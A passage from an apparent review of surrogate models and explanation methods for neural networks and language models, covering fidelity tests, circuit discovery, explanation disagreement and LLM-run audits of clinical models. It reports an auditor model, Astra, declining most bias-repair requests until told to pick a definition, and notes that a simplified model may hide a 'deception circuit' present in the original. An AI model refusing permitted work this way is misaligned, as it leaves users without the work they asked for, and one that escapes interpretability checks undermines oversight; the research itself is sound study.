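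Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model for classifying text, and on two sets of questions about longer passages with Llama 3.2 3B. For each prompt, they measured R² on 10,000 random masks. For long inputs, SPEX reproduced the outputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score each part separately, including LIME and SHAP. On short film reviews, an older interaction method came close, but the computation it needed rose quickly with length. SPEX can improve on linear surrogates even where they work well, because a weighted sum can capture much of a model's response and still miss the effect of a double negative.

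A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to need fewer queries. It cites research on a "staircase" property, in which networks use simpler terms to learn larger interactions. The test function has this property, because x1 matters both alone and together with x2. A search that starts with x1 can therefore find x1·x2 by adding one input. If the function returned only 2·x1·x2, neither input would matter alone, so the search would have no input to start from.

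### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the model's probability for a response that the analyst specifies, which many APIs don't provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) developed ESCI, which needs only text. They first collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a second network to give each pair a score, called its energy, that is low for real pairs and high for false ones. Some false pairs contain a response by a person or another model, and others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response.

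A third network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences for any chosen sentence of the response. Its training rewards selections that have low energy together with the chosen sentence and leave a remainder with high energy. Rezaee and colleagues call the energy network a surrogate, but people can't read it as they can a weighted sum or a tree, so the interpreter's selection serves as the explanation.

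The energy network performed best when trained on both kinds of false pairs. Rezaee and colleagues tested whether it ranked the prompt sentence that led to a response above a distracting sentence on the same topic. It did so in 57.2 percent of cases when trained only on responses by other writers, 84.2 percent when trained only on mismatched parts, and 95.4 percent when trained on both.

To test the selections, they had two models write short biographies from lists of facts. They gave each model only the selected facts and used another network to score whether the new text still implied the chosen sentence. They then repeated this with the selected facts removed. The difference between the two scores should be large and positive:

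| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words in the fact and the sentence | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.120 | 0.240 |
| LIME, adapted to text-only models | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| Asking the model that wrote the biography | 0.066 | 0.289 |

LIME did slightly better than ESCI on both models. ESCI beat the models' explanations of their own responses only for Llama, though Rezaee and colleagues don't limit their claim to that model. When they measured how close the new text came in meaning to the chosen sentence, even matching words did much better than ESCI, with a difference of 0.240 against 0.023 on Llama. They attribute this to direct overlap in wording. The scores fell only modestly when the selected facts were missing, from 0.620 to 0.512 for ESCI on Llama, perhaps because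 a model can fill gaps with what it learned in training.

ESCI's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. Its training takes 20,000 queries, after which it needs none, while LIME used 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of 15 sentences. ESCI therefore uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. If 32 queries per prompt were enough, as for ContextCite in the Antarctica example, the totals would be equal at 625 prompts, although text-only answers are noisier and would probably need more queries. ESCI has to be retrained for each target model, and the versions tested so far are specific to one kind of task.

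### An open model in place of a closed one

Researchers also use "surrogate" for an open-weight model that stands in for a closed one. They can inspect the open model's internal workings, though it is just as hard to interpret as the closed model and was not trained to copy it. Whether their findings apply to the closed model depends on how similar the two are.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded the log-odds of the answer, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change. They compared models by r², the square of the correlation. Unlike R², it ignores differences in scale, so two models have an r² of 1 if one's log-odds are always twice the other's.

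| Comparison on BoolQ | Median r² |
|---|---:|
| Predictions, all pairs of models | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence, all pairs | 0.451 |
| Predictions, open model and closed model | 0.669 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence, open model and closed model | 0.404 |
| Effects of deleting a word, all pairs | 0.168 |
| Attention, pairs of open models | 0.904 |
| Attention in one model and deletion effects in another | 0.002 |

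So two models can give similar answers for different reasons. Noise isn't the main cause of the low agreement on deletions, since the highest attainable r², estimated from repeated measurements, is at least 0.913.

However, part of the gap comes from pooling questions with different answers. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 5 when the answer is yes and −5 when it is no, each with independent noise of variance 5. Their r² is then 0.69, even though their log-odds are unrelated among questions with the same answer. This shared dependence on the answer cancels out in the deletion effects. Chlenski and colleagues therefore analysed the two kinds of question separately. The r² for predictions fell to 0.498 for yes and 0.407 for no, while the r² for deletions was 0.428 and 0.429. On questions that both models answered correctly, the models agreed more closely on deletions than on predictions.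 This comparison covers only a selected part of the data, but it suggests that the pooled results exaggerate the difference in agreement.

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one, and researchers have often treated them as a sign of which tokens matter. The open models had very similar attention patterns, but these patterns barely predicted the effects of deletions. Finding the same attention pattern in several open models therefore gives little reason to expect that a closed model relies on the same sentences.

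An open model can still be a useful surrogate for some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support to the answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for choosing by word overlap and 29 percent for chance. In the other prompts, Qwen was right only 47 percent of the time. Its confidence in its own answer didn't help identify the prompts where it was reliable.

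All eleven models date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been superseded. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs return no probabilities. A stand-in would be most valuable for these models, since outsiders have the least direct information about them, but researchers can't check its validity this way without the probabilities.

### Wording and ordinary use

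The coefficients of a surrogate also depend on how the analyst writes the prompt. Han and colleagues claim that their approach relies little on the wording, but they report no test with reworded prompts. They did vary which risk factors the prompt listed, and GPT-4's coefficients changed considerably:

| Change in the prompt | Prompt lists 20 factors | Prompt lists 8 factors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Male instead of female | 6.2 | 13.5 |
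| Current smoker instead of non-smoker | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| Diabetes | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| High blood pressure | 9.0 | 3.8 |

In data on real patients, such changes could arise because the factors are correlated. Here the factors were independent, so leaving some out of the regression would not by itself change the other coefficients. GPT-4 must have responded differently to the shorter prompts. The effect of being male on GPT-4's assessment of cardiovascular risk therefore depends on the prompt.

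Related questions can also give inconsistent results. GPT-4's estimates of lung capacity were only 0.013 litres lower for Black men than for White men, but its estimates of the air exhaled in the first second were 0.263 litres lower. An auditor who asked only the first question would have found almost no racial difference. A coefficient also measures the response to the words in the prompt, which may not match the input's label. For the last row of the table, Han and colleagues list the input as treatment for high blood pressure, but their example prompts mention only high blood pressure itself.

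Han and colleagues required the models to answer with only a number, whereas in ordinary use a doctor might paste in a page of notes, ask follow-up questions and let the model reason before it answers. They ran the formulas, but not the language models, on data from UK Biobank, so their R² values don't show how well the formulas match the models on realistic patients. They avoided querying the models with real records because of privacy and because the models might have seen the data in training.

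Prompt deletion has a similar limitation, since a passage with half its sentences missing is unlike most prompts people write. ContextCite removes the text, while SPEX replaces it with a mask, and a model may respond differently to the two. Chlenski and colleagues warn that deletions can have unintended effects and suggest testing changes that preserve the meaning. Their results come from questions with a few fixed answers, while most people use language models to write open-ended text.

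An analyst can measure the effect of wording without extra queries by varying the prompt as part of the input design. With 20,000 simulated patients, the analyst could write five versions of the prompt, assign each patient to one at random, and add interactions between the version and the other inputs to the regression. If the difference between Black and White patients is similar in all five versions, it is more likely to appear with other prompts. If it varies, the analyst should report the range instead of a single coefficient.

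## Testing whether a surrogate is faithful

Analysts often support a surrogate with a single score, such as an R² of 0.95. The meaning of that score depends on which inputs they used and what they compared the surrogate g with:

| Question | Comparison | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does g match the network on the kind of input it was fitted to? | g and f on new inputs drawn in the same way | R², mean absolute difference, share of cases given the same class |
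| Does g match the network elsewhere? | g and f on inputs drawn in a different way | The same measures, or the largest difference |
| Does g describe the world the network was trained on? | g and real outcomes | R² against the outcomes, tests on new cases |

The answers can differ for the same surrogate. For example, 2 + x1 matches the test function exactly on records where x1 = x2 but is wrong on every other input. An analyst can answer the questions about the network by querying it more, but needs data on what actually happened to answer the question about the world.

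The choice of measure also matters, because R² depends on how much the network's outputs vary. The surrogate x1 misses every output of the test function by 2. Its R² is 0.2 on all four inputs, 0.56 on the two with x2 = 1 (where the outputs are 3 and −3), and −3 on the two with x2 = −1 (where the outputs are −1 and 1). The mean absolute difference is 2 in all three cases, so it is better for comparing groups of inputs. Correlations ignore differences in scale, so they can be high even when the surrogate's outputs are too large or too small.

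### Matching the network and predicting outcomes

Jackson Eshbaugh compared fidelity with accuracy in *Faithful to What?*. For each data set, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs, and fitted another linear model directly to the data. The results for medical insurance costs were:

| Comparison | R² |
|---|---:|
| Surrogate and network | 0.92 |
| Network and true costs | 0.87 |
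| Linear model fitted to the data and true costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate and true costs | 0.67 |

An ordinary regression would have been better than the surrogate for learning about insurance costs. The surrogate leaves only 8 percent of the variation in the network's outputs unexplained, but that 8 percent can include much of what makes the network more accurate than a linear model.

Even so, 0.67 looks too low. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares captures the entire linear part of the network. If it predicts worse than the best linear model, part of the network's error must be linear. Here that part would be 0.11 of the variation in costs (0.78 − 0.67), out of a total network error of 0.13. If all four scores came from the same cases, a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Training is unlikely to leave an error that is so easy to correct, so part of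 the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the models. The study gives no margins of error for these scores.

For California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on homes in the middle 80 percent of the income distribution, then also tested both models on the lowest and highest 10 percent. The errors below are root-mean-square errors against the true prices:

| Income group | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error minus network's |
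|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle 80 percent | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10 percent | 0.289 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10 percent | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

Fidelity was about the same in the highest income group as in the middle group, but in the highest group the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Fidelity therefore did not reflect the network's much lower accuracy in that group.

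Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity in the lowest income group to the network behaving nonlinearly there. But R² also falls when the network's outputs vary less, as in the example with x2 = −1, and predicted prices may vary less in this group. The mean absolute difference between the surrogate's and the network's predictions would help distinguish the two explanations.

The study covers only three data sets, one of them artificial, and uses small networks with one or two hidden layers of at most 128 units. All the surrogates are linear, so the results don't show how well trees or additive surrogates would do.

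### Simplified networks outside their training conditions

Dan Friedman, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model that closely matches the original network in training conditions also matches it in new ones. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and simplified their internal workings. The resulting models are therefore not metamodels in the sense used here, but analysts rely on them in the same way.

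Friedman and colleagues first trained networks to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. Such a network finds the matching opening bracket by comparing vectors it computes for each position. They reduced these vectors to four dimensions. On strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers. The reduced vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lose finer details.

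Another simplification, which made each position attend to only one earlier position, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on everything except strings nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. An analyst could therefore expect a network to do either worse or better in new conditions than it really does, depending on the simplification.

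Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time (a head is a component that selects which earlier text to use). The simplified networks matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying one particular head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 percent for Java and to as little as 61 percent for the other languages. But the researchers found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the gaps may differ in size in large language models.

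*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) offers a likely reason for such gaps. A network can represent one feature more strongly than another, even when both matter. In one small network, the two directions in which internal values varied most were enough to preserve an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance with fewer than four directions.

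Later research found a related problem with circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers isolate to explain how it performs a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, score a circuit at 1 if it reproduces the full model's performance and at 0 if it does no better than the model with the circuit disabled. They made 32 variants of four simple tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Across three language models, circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the model had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

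High scores also did not show whether a circuit contained one mechanism or several. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box-task circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Yet a single circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. Most of its connections came from the two separate circuits.

The scores depend on how researchers replace the parts outside the circuit, much as LIME's results for images can depend on whether a missing patch is grey or blurred. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and checked whether the higher-scoring one also behaved more like the model on new examples. For one task, the ranking was wrong in 4.4 percent of comparisons when the replacement values came from other inputs and in 53.4 percent when they were zeros. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*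 (2026) points out that agreement on a single input is even weaker evidence, because two very different functions can give the same output for it.

These results matter for safety checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers researchers who look for a "deception circuit" in a simplified model and find none. The original model may still contain one, because the two models can produce the same outputs through different computations.

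### When methods disagree about one prediction

Another way to check an explanation is to compare it with one from a different method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviewees mostly compared the top-ranked inputs, their order and their signs, so Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into scores. Suppose one method ranks income, debts and age highest for a loan decision, and another ranks debts, income and years in the current job highest. The lists share two of three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No input has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0.

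"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients. For a small network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had rank agreements below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 across patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 across pixels.

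Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. For the test function at (1, −1), LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood returns coefficients of −1 for x1 and 2 for x2, while SHAP returns attributions of 0 and −1. They disagree about whether x1 matters and about the sign of x2's effect, but both are correct. LIME estimates how the output responds to small changes in the inputs, while SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the inputs.

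The same distinction may explain a pattern in Krishna and colleagues' results. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two measure contributions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same inputs and fill in absent inputs the same way before treating a disagreement as a fault. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) gives another example of methods responding differently to the same change. When the researchers sorted age into bins, changes in SHAP's attribution for age correlated with changes in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME the correlation was about 0.10, possibly because the constant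 term in its weighted sum can absorb an overall shift in the output. But LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs, which could have hidden a real effect.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement between comparable methods to two sources, interactions and dependence between inputs. Its method divides the input space into regions where both are weak. For the test function, splitting by x2 is enough. As with CLIME's constraints, neither region then contains an interaction for the methods to treat differently, but each explanation applies only within its region.

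A different response is to change the network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of the training objective. This can't help someone who has to explain an existing network, and the explanations may agree but still be wrong. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP both fit weighted sums, so both can miss the same interaction between inputs.

Attributions can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies only SHAP to models that make the same predictions and finds that their attributions can still differ. An attribution may therefore reflect the type of model the analyst chose as well as the data.

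People often lack a good way to choose between explanations that disagree. In 86 percent of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it.

### Planting a fault

To find out which explanation is right, researchers need a model for which they already know the answer. They can plant a fault in a model and check whether a method finds it, as LIME's developers did with wolves and snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this systematically in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), planting several kinds of fault and recording which methods revealed each.

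One deliberate fault was a set of training images in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell the two backgrounds apart 97 percent of the time with no animal in the picture. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods correctly highlighted the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, their maps scored 0.78 to 0.98 for similarity to a reference map that gave all the importance to the background.

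The methods did much worse with wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10 percent of the training images and compared the explanations with those from a network trained on correct labels. The two networks' explanations for mislabelled images were very similar, with similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99, so they were unlikely to reveal the errors. To test another fault, they replaced the trained weights in the network's upper layers with random ones. Several methods that work backwards through the network produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps can't show what the upper layers have learned.

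People can also fail to act on a fault that a method reveals. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. They saw each model's predictions, along with explanations from three gradient-based methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The median ratings for the model that relied on backgrounds were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Many participants noticed that the explanations highlighted the wrong part of the image, but they did not clearly reject the model. For the other faults, they judged the models mainly by their wrong predictions.

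Planted faults can make a method look better than it would in practice. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) notes that a planted clue must be strong enough for the network to learn but should also look natural. It also criticises tests that show people only cases containing the fault, because in real use someone first has to find those cases.

### An audit of stroke models through queries

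Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used planted faults to test whether a language model could do the whole job of querying a prediction model, writing a surrogate and reporting problems. Their auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026.

They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each patient at the start, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. With patients who joined up to March 1995, they trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three faulty copies of each of these eight models by adding a function δ to its output f, which is on the log-odds scale:

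- An underestimated group: δ = −1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being at least 80 and having a certain type of stroke. This lowers a predicted risk of 50 percent to 27 percent.
- A reversed risk factor: δ = −2·(f(x) − f(x_ref)), where x_ref is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value. If having the factor raised the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowers them by 0.8.
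- An implausible step: δ = 1 or −1 above some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

Astra audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which had faults. It could run calculations and query the model, but not see the model's workings or any patient records. In each run, it had to return a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships, in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang set the main rules for judging the results before the first run.

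The surrogates' fidelity was measured on patients who joined the trial from April 1995 onward. For comparison, an analyst fitted an additive surrogate to each model's outputs on the training patients.

| Kind of model | Astra's R² | Analyst's R² | Astra's mean difference | Analyst's mean difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
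| Combined decision trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

Astra constructed its own inputs, yet its surrogates matched the models on real patients. In the earlier credit card example, by contrast, a tree fitted to artificial clients failed on real ones. The neural networks were the hardest to match. A difference of 0.269 in log-odds would change a predicted risk of 50 percent to about 57 or 43 percent.

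However, Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra would write a better surrogate of the same length. Liu and Yang accept that a clinician couldn't read a surrogate as long as Astra's at a glance.

A surrogate can also have a high R² and still miss a planted fault. If the fault lowers the log-odds by 1 for 6 percent of patients, that effect has a variance of 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.056. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 2, a surrogate could leave out the fault and lose only about 0.03 of its R². The separate list of problems is therefore a more direct test.

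Astra reported the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, where the fault reversed the effect of a visual and spatial disorder. That effect, 0.29 in the original model, was the smallest of those reversed. The three runs on each model always agreed, so there were effectively 24 independent tests, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate is 80 to 99 percent. Astra listed the fault first in 68 of the 69 runs that reported it.

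A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 faults using only queries. It had an advantage because they knew the three kinds of fault and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra also had help, because its prompt listed exactly these three kinds of problem to look for, though it didn't mention planted faults. The study therefore doesn't show whether Astra would find a kind of fault not described in its prompt.

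Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports by querying the models. A reported step or group passed if its average effect was at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a reversed risk factor passed if its average effect had the wrong sign. They had expected at most 10 percent to fail, but 60 percent did. After seeing this, they sorted the failures into three groups:

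| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true for at least 5 percent of patients | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most failed reports described something real but small. Many came from tree-based models, whose outputs always change in steps. Still, Astra listed an average of 17.3 problems for models without a planted fault and 10.0 for models with one. A user would need to check each report with further queries to find the serious ones.

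The unexpected relationships were a test of whether the audits revealed anything about stroke patients. Liu and Yang counted a relationship as holding if it had the stated direction and was statistically significant in the later patients. They compared Astra's suggestions with three other sources and repeated the comparison for relationships that had already passed the same test on the training patients:

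| Source | Suggestions | Held in later patients | Held, after a check on training patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Astra | 601 | 11% | 33% |
| Regression search of the training data | 101 | 28% | 30% |
| Pairs with the highest H statistic | 348 | 10% | 23% |
| Random pairs | 348 | 6% | 12% |

The regression search returned only its strongest candidates, so the figures after the training check are the fairer comparison. By those figures, Astra did about as well as the search. If each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of Astra's suggestions passed both tests, but the search had also found 16 of them. Faithful surrogates gave little new knowledge about patients, because much of what they described was noise that the models had learned.

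The study used one language model and one data set, which is public and may have been in Astra's training data. The faults were also large, and smaller ones could be hard to distinguish from the many minor irregularities that Astra reported.

### Queries compared with access to the weights

In a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor who can inspect a network's weights does better than one who can only query it. They used neural networks with between 105 and 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Many of the networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that starts to rise when a laboratory value exceeds 6, or an interaction between two laboratory values.

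Astra either read the weights in its prompt without tools, used a calculator that gave it the weights, or used a calculator that gave it only the network's predictions. The table shows the results for networks with 3,457 weights. The strength ratio is the strength of the planted relationship in Astra's surrogate divided by its strength in the network, so 1 is a perfect match. A relationship counted as found if the ratio was at least 0.5.

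| Access | Threshold found | Strength ratio | Interaction found | Strength ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights, no tools | 3 of 3 | 0.52–1.43 | 1 of 3 | 0.00–2.39 |
| Weights and calculator | 3 of 3 | 1.02–1.03 | 3 of 3 | 0.97–1.03 |
| Queries and calculator | 3 of 3 | 1.03–1.07 | 3 of 3 | 1.02–1.10 |

Without tools, Astra was reliable only on smaller networks. With the calculator, it found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, including those on the largest networks. Twelve of the 39 runs used only queries. In the stroke study, the surrogates for the two neural networks without planted faults had a mean R² of 0.951 with access to the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. For models of this size, a hospital could therefore have a vendor's network audited without asking for its weights.

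When Astra had no tools, its instructions greatly affected how often it declined requests. With a one-sentence instruction, it declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a biased group, often because the request didn't define what counted as normal. After Liu and Yang told it to choose a reasonable definition and continue, it declined none of 24 requests.

In another test, the training data lacked many deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated their risk. With the calculator, Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six runs, three of which used only queries. A simple script found the group in under a second, but with an age limit of 70 instead of 65. As before, the people who wrote the script knew what kind of group to look for.

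Liu and Yang wrote the formula for the simulated outcomes, so they could also tell which relationships in the networks were false. Networks trained with a planted threshold contained interactions between laboratory values that were not in the formula. Three networks trained on different random samples of the same patients all contained one of these interactions, with strengths of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85. An accurate surrogate of any of these networks would include the false interaction, and comparing the three would seem to confirm it.

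## Whether a faithful surrogate explains the network

Suppose a surrogate has passed its tests and matches the network on new inputs, including some unlike those in the original queries. Researchers still disagree about whether it explains the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should not rely on such explanations for decisions like bail or medical treatment. The argument runs as follows:

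1. A surrogate that agreed with the network on every input could replace it, so nobody would need the network.
2. A surrogate that sometimes disagrees is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the network in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent.
3. People who receive an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the network.
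4. An interpretable model can usually be just as accurate, so the organisation should use one from the start.

### What an imperfect surrogate gets wrong

A perfect surrogate can replace the network only if it covers every input, and it helps people only if they can understand it. An exact tree with 1,024 leaves would be little easier to understand than the network. Many explanations cover only some inputs, so they can be entirely correct without making the network redundant. For example, the formula 3·x1 reproduces the test function exactly when x2 = 1 but is wrong when x2 = −1.

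The rate of disagreement is also a poor estimate of how many explanations are wrong, because a surrogate can give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin considers this the more important problem and gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the race term may only have picked up effects of age and criminal history that a linear model misses. This mistake is hardest to avoid when the analyst can't change race alone and has only records, as in Tan and colleagues' audit of the same score. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

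Whether people can tell where a surrogate is wrong depends on what they have access to. The three-leaf tree for the test function is exact when x1 = 1 and off by 2 when x1 = −1, so a bank that measures the error in each leaf knows which explanations to distrust. The bank can also query the network about a particular applicant and compare its output with the tree's. The applicant can do neither, so Rudin's objection is strongest for people who cannot check the explanation they receive. A bank can partly answer the objection by reporting these checks with each explanation.

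### Whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists

Rudin's main example is a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks got 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms would contain an error.

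However, COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The example shows that a short list of rules can match a secret score, but not that it can match a complex network.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. This is better evidence, but Rudin limits the general claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income or age. Even for such data, the earlier examples are mixed. The formulas for the yacht data predicted as well as the network, but a linear model of medical insurance costs did worse than the network. A more flexible interpretable model might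 have closed that gap.

For images and text, the assumption is harder to defend. Rudin acknowledges deep learning's major advantages in computer vision but expects researchers can build some interpretability into such networks. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, object that these models are often only partly interpretable. Some language networks, for example, combine information about words in a sum whose weights people can read. But an opaque network computes the quantities in that sum and may already have mixed information from several words, so a large weight doesn't show that a particular word mattered. Madsen and colleagues also point out that many companies lack the expertise to build interpretable models, so they buy general-purpose ones.

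They are equally critical of explaining a network after training, where they see few successes. They suggest that this approach may suit cases where someone can test the result, such as drug discovery, where a laboratory can check a hypothesis drawn from the explanation.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule has the advantage of testing, in each case, whether an interpretable model can match the black box's accuracy. Neither rule helps an auditor who has to find out what an existing network does.

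### Surrogates as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that surrogates can provide real understanding even though they work differently from the network and sometimes disagree with it, because successful scientific models share both features. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas molecules as if they never interacted, but it predicts the behaviour of gases well under certain conditions. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Idealisations remove complications so that people can see one pattern clearly. In the bat model, the pattern is that sharing food benefits each bat in the long run.

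An idealisation typically makes a model simpler, marks factors that make no important difference, and directs attention to a pattern that people care about. LIME can do all three by fitting a short weighted sum, setting most coefficients to zero, and concentrating on small changes to a case. Fleisher doesn't treat these features as proof of success, since a badly mistaken model can also be simple, and accepts that successful uses of such methods may still be rare.

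Physicists know where the gas law fails, and they can add terms for the interactions between molecules to check that these matter little elsewhere. A surrogate likewise needs a stated range of inputs, a measured error within that range, and evidence that whatever it leaves out makes little difference there. The weighted sum that describes the test function near (1, 1) meets these requirements for small changes, because its error there is known and tiny.

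Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts the comparison but argues that LIME and SHAP often fail as idealisations. A simplification can also mislead. One Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so it put too much of the blame on farms. Sullivan considers three possible tests for a surrogate:

- Map: the surrogate and the network give the same output for every input.
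- Elimination: the network's decision stays the same when the analyst removes any combination of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- Probability: the surrogate passes one of the other tests with at least a chosen probability.

LIME fails the elimination test at (1, −1) in the earlier example where it gives x1 a coefficient of zero. A network that approves applicants when the test function is positive would reject the applicant at (1, −1) but approve them if x1 were flipped.

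Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies the elimination test, though measuring the precision of an anchor comes close. If an explanation treats 20 inputs as irrelevant, a complete test would involve removing more than a million combinations of them, so an analyst would have to test a sample.

### Matching the explanation to the question

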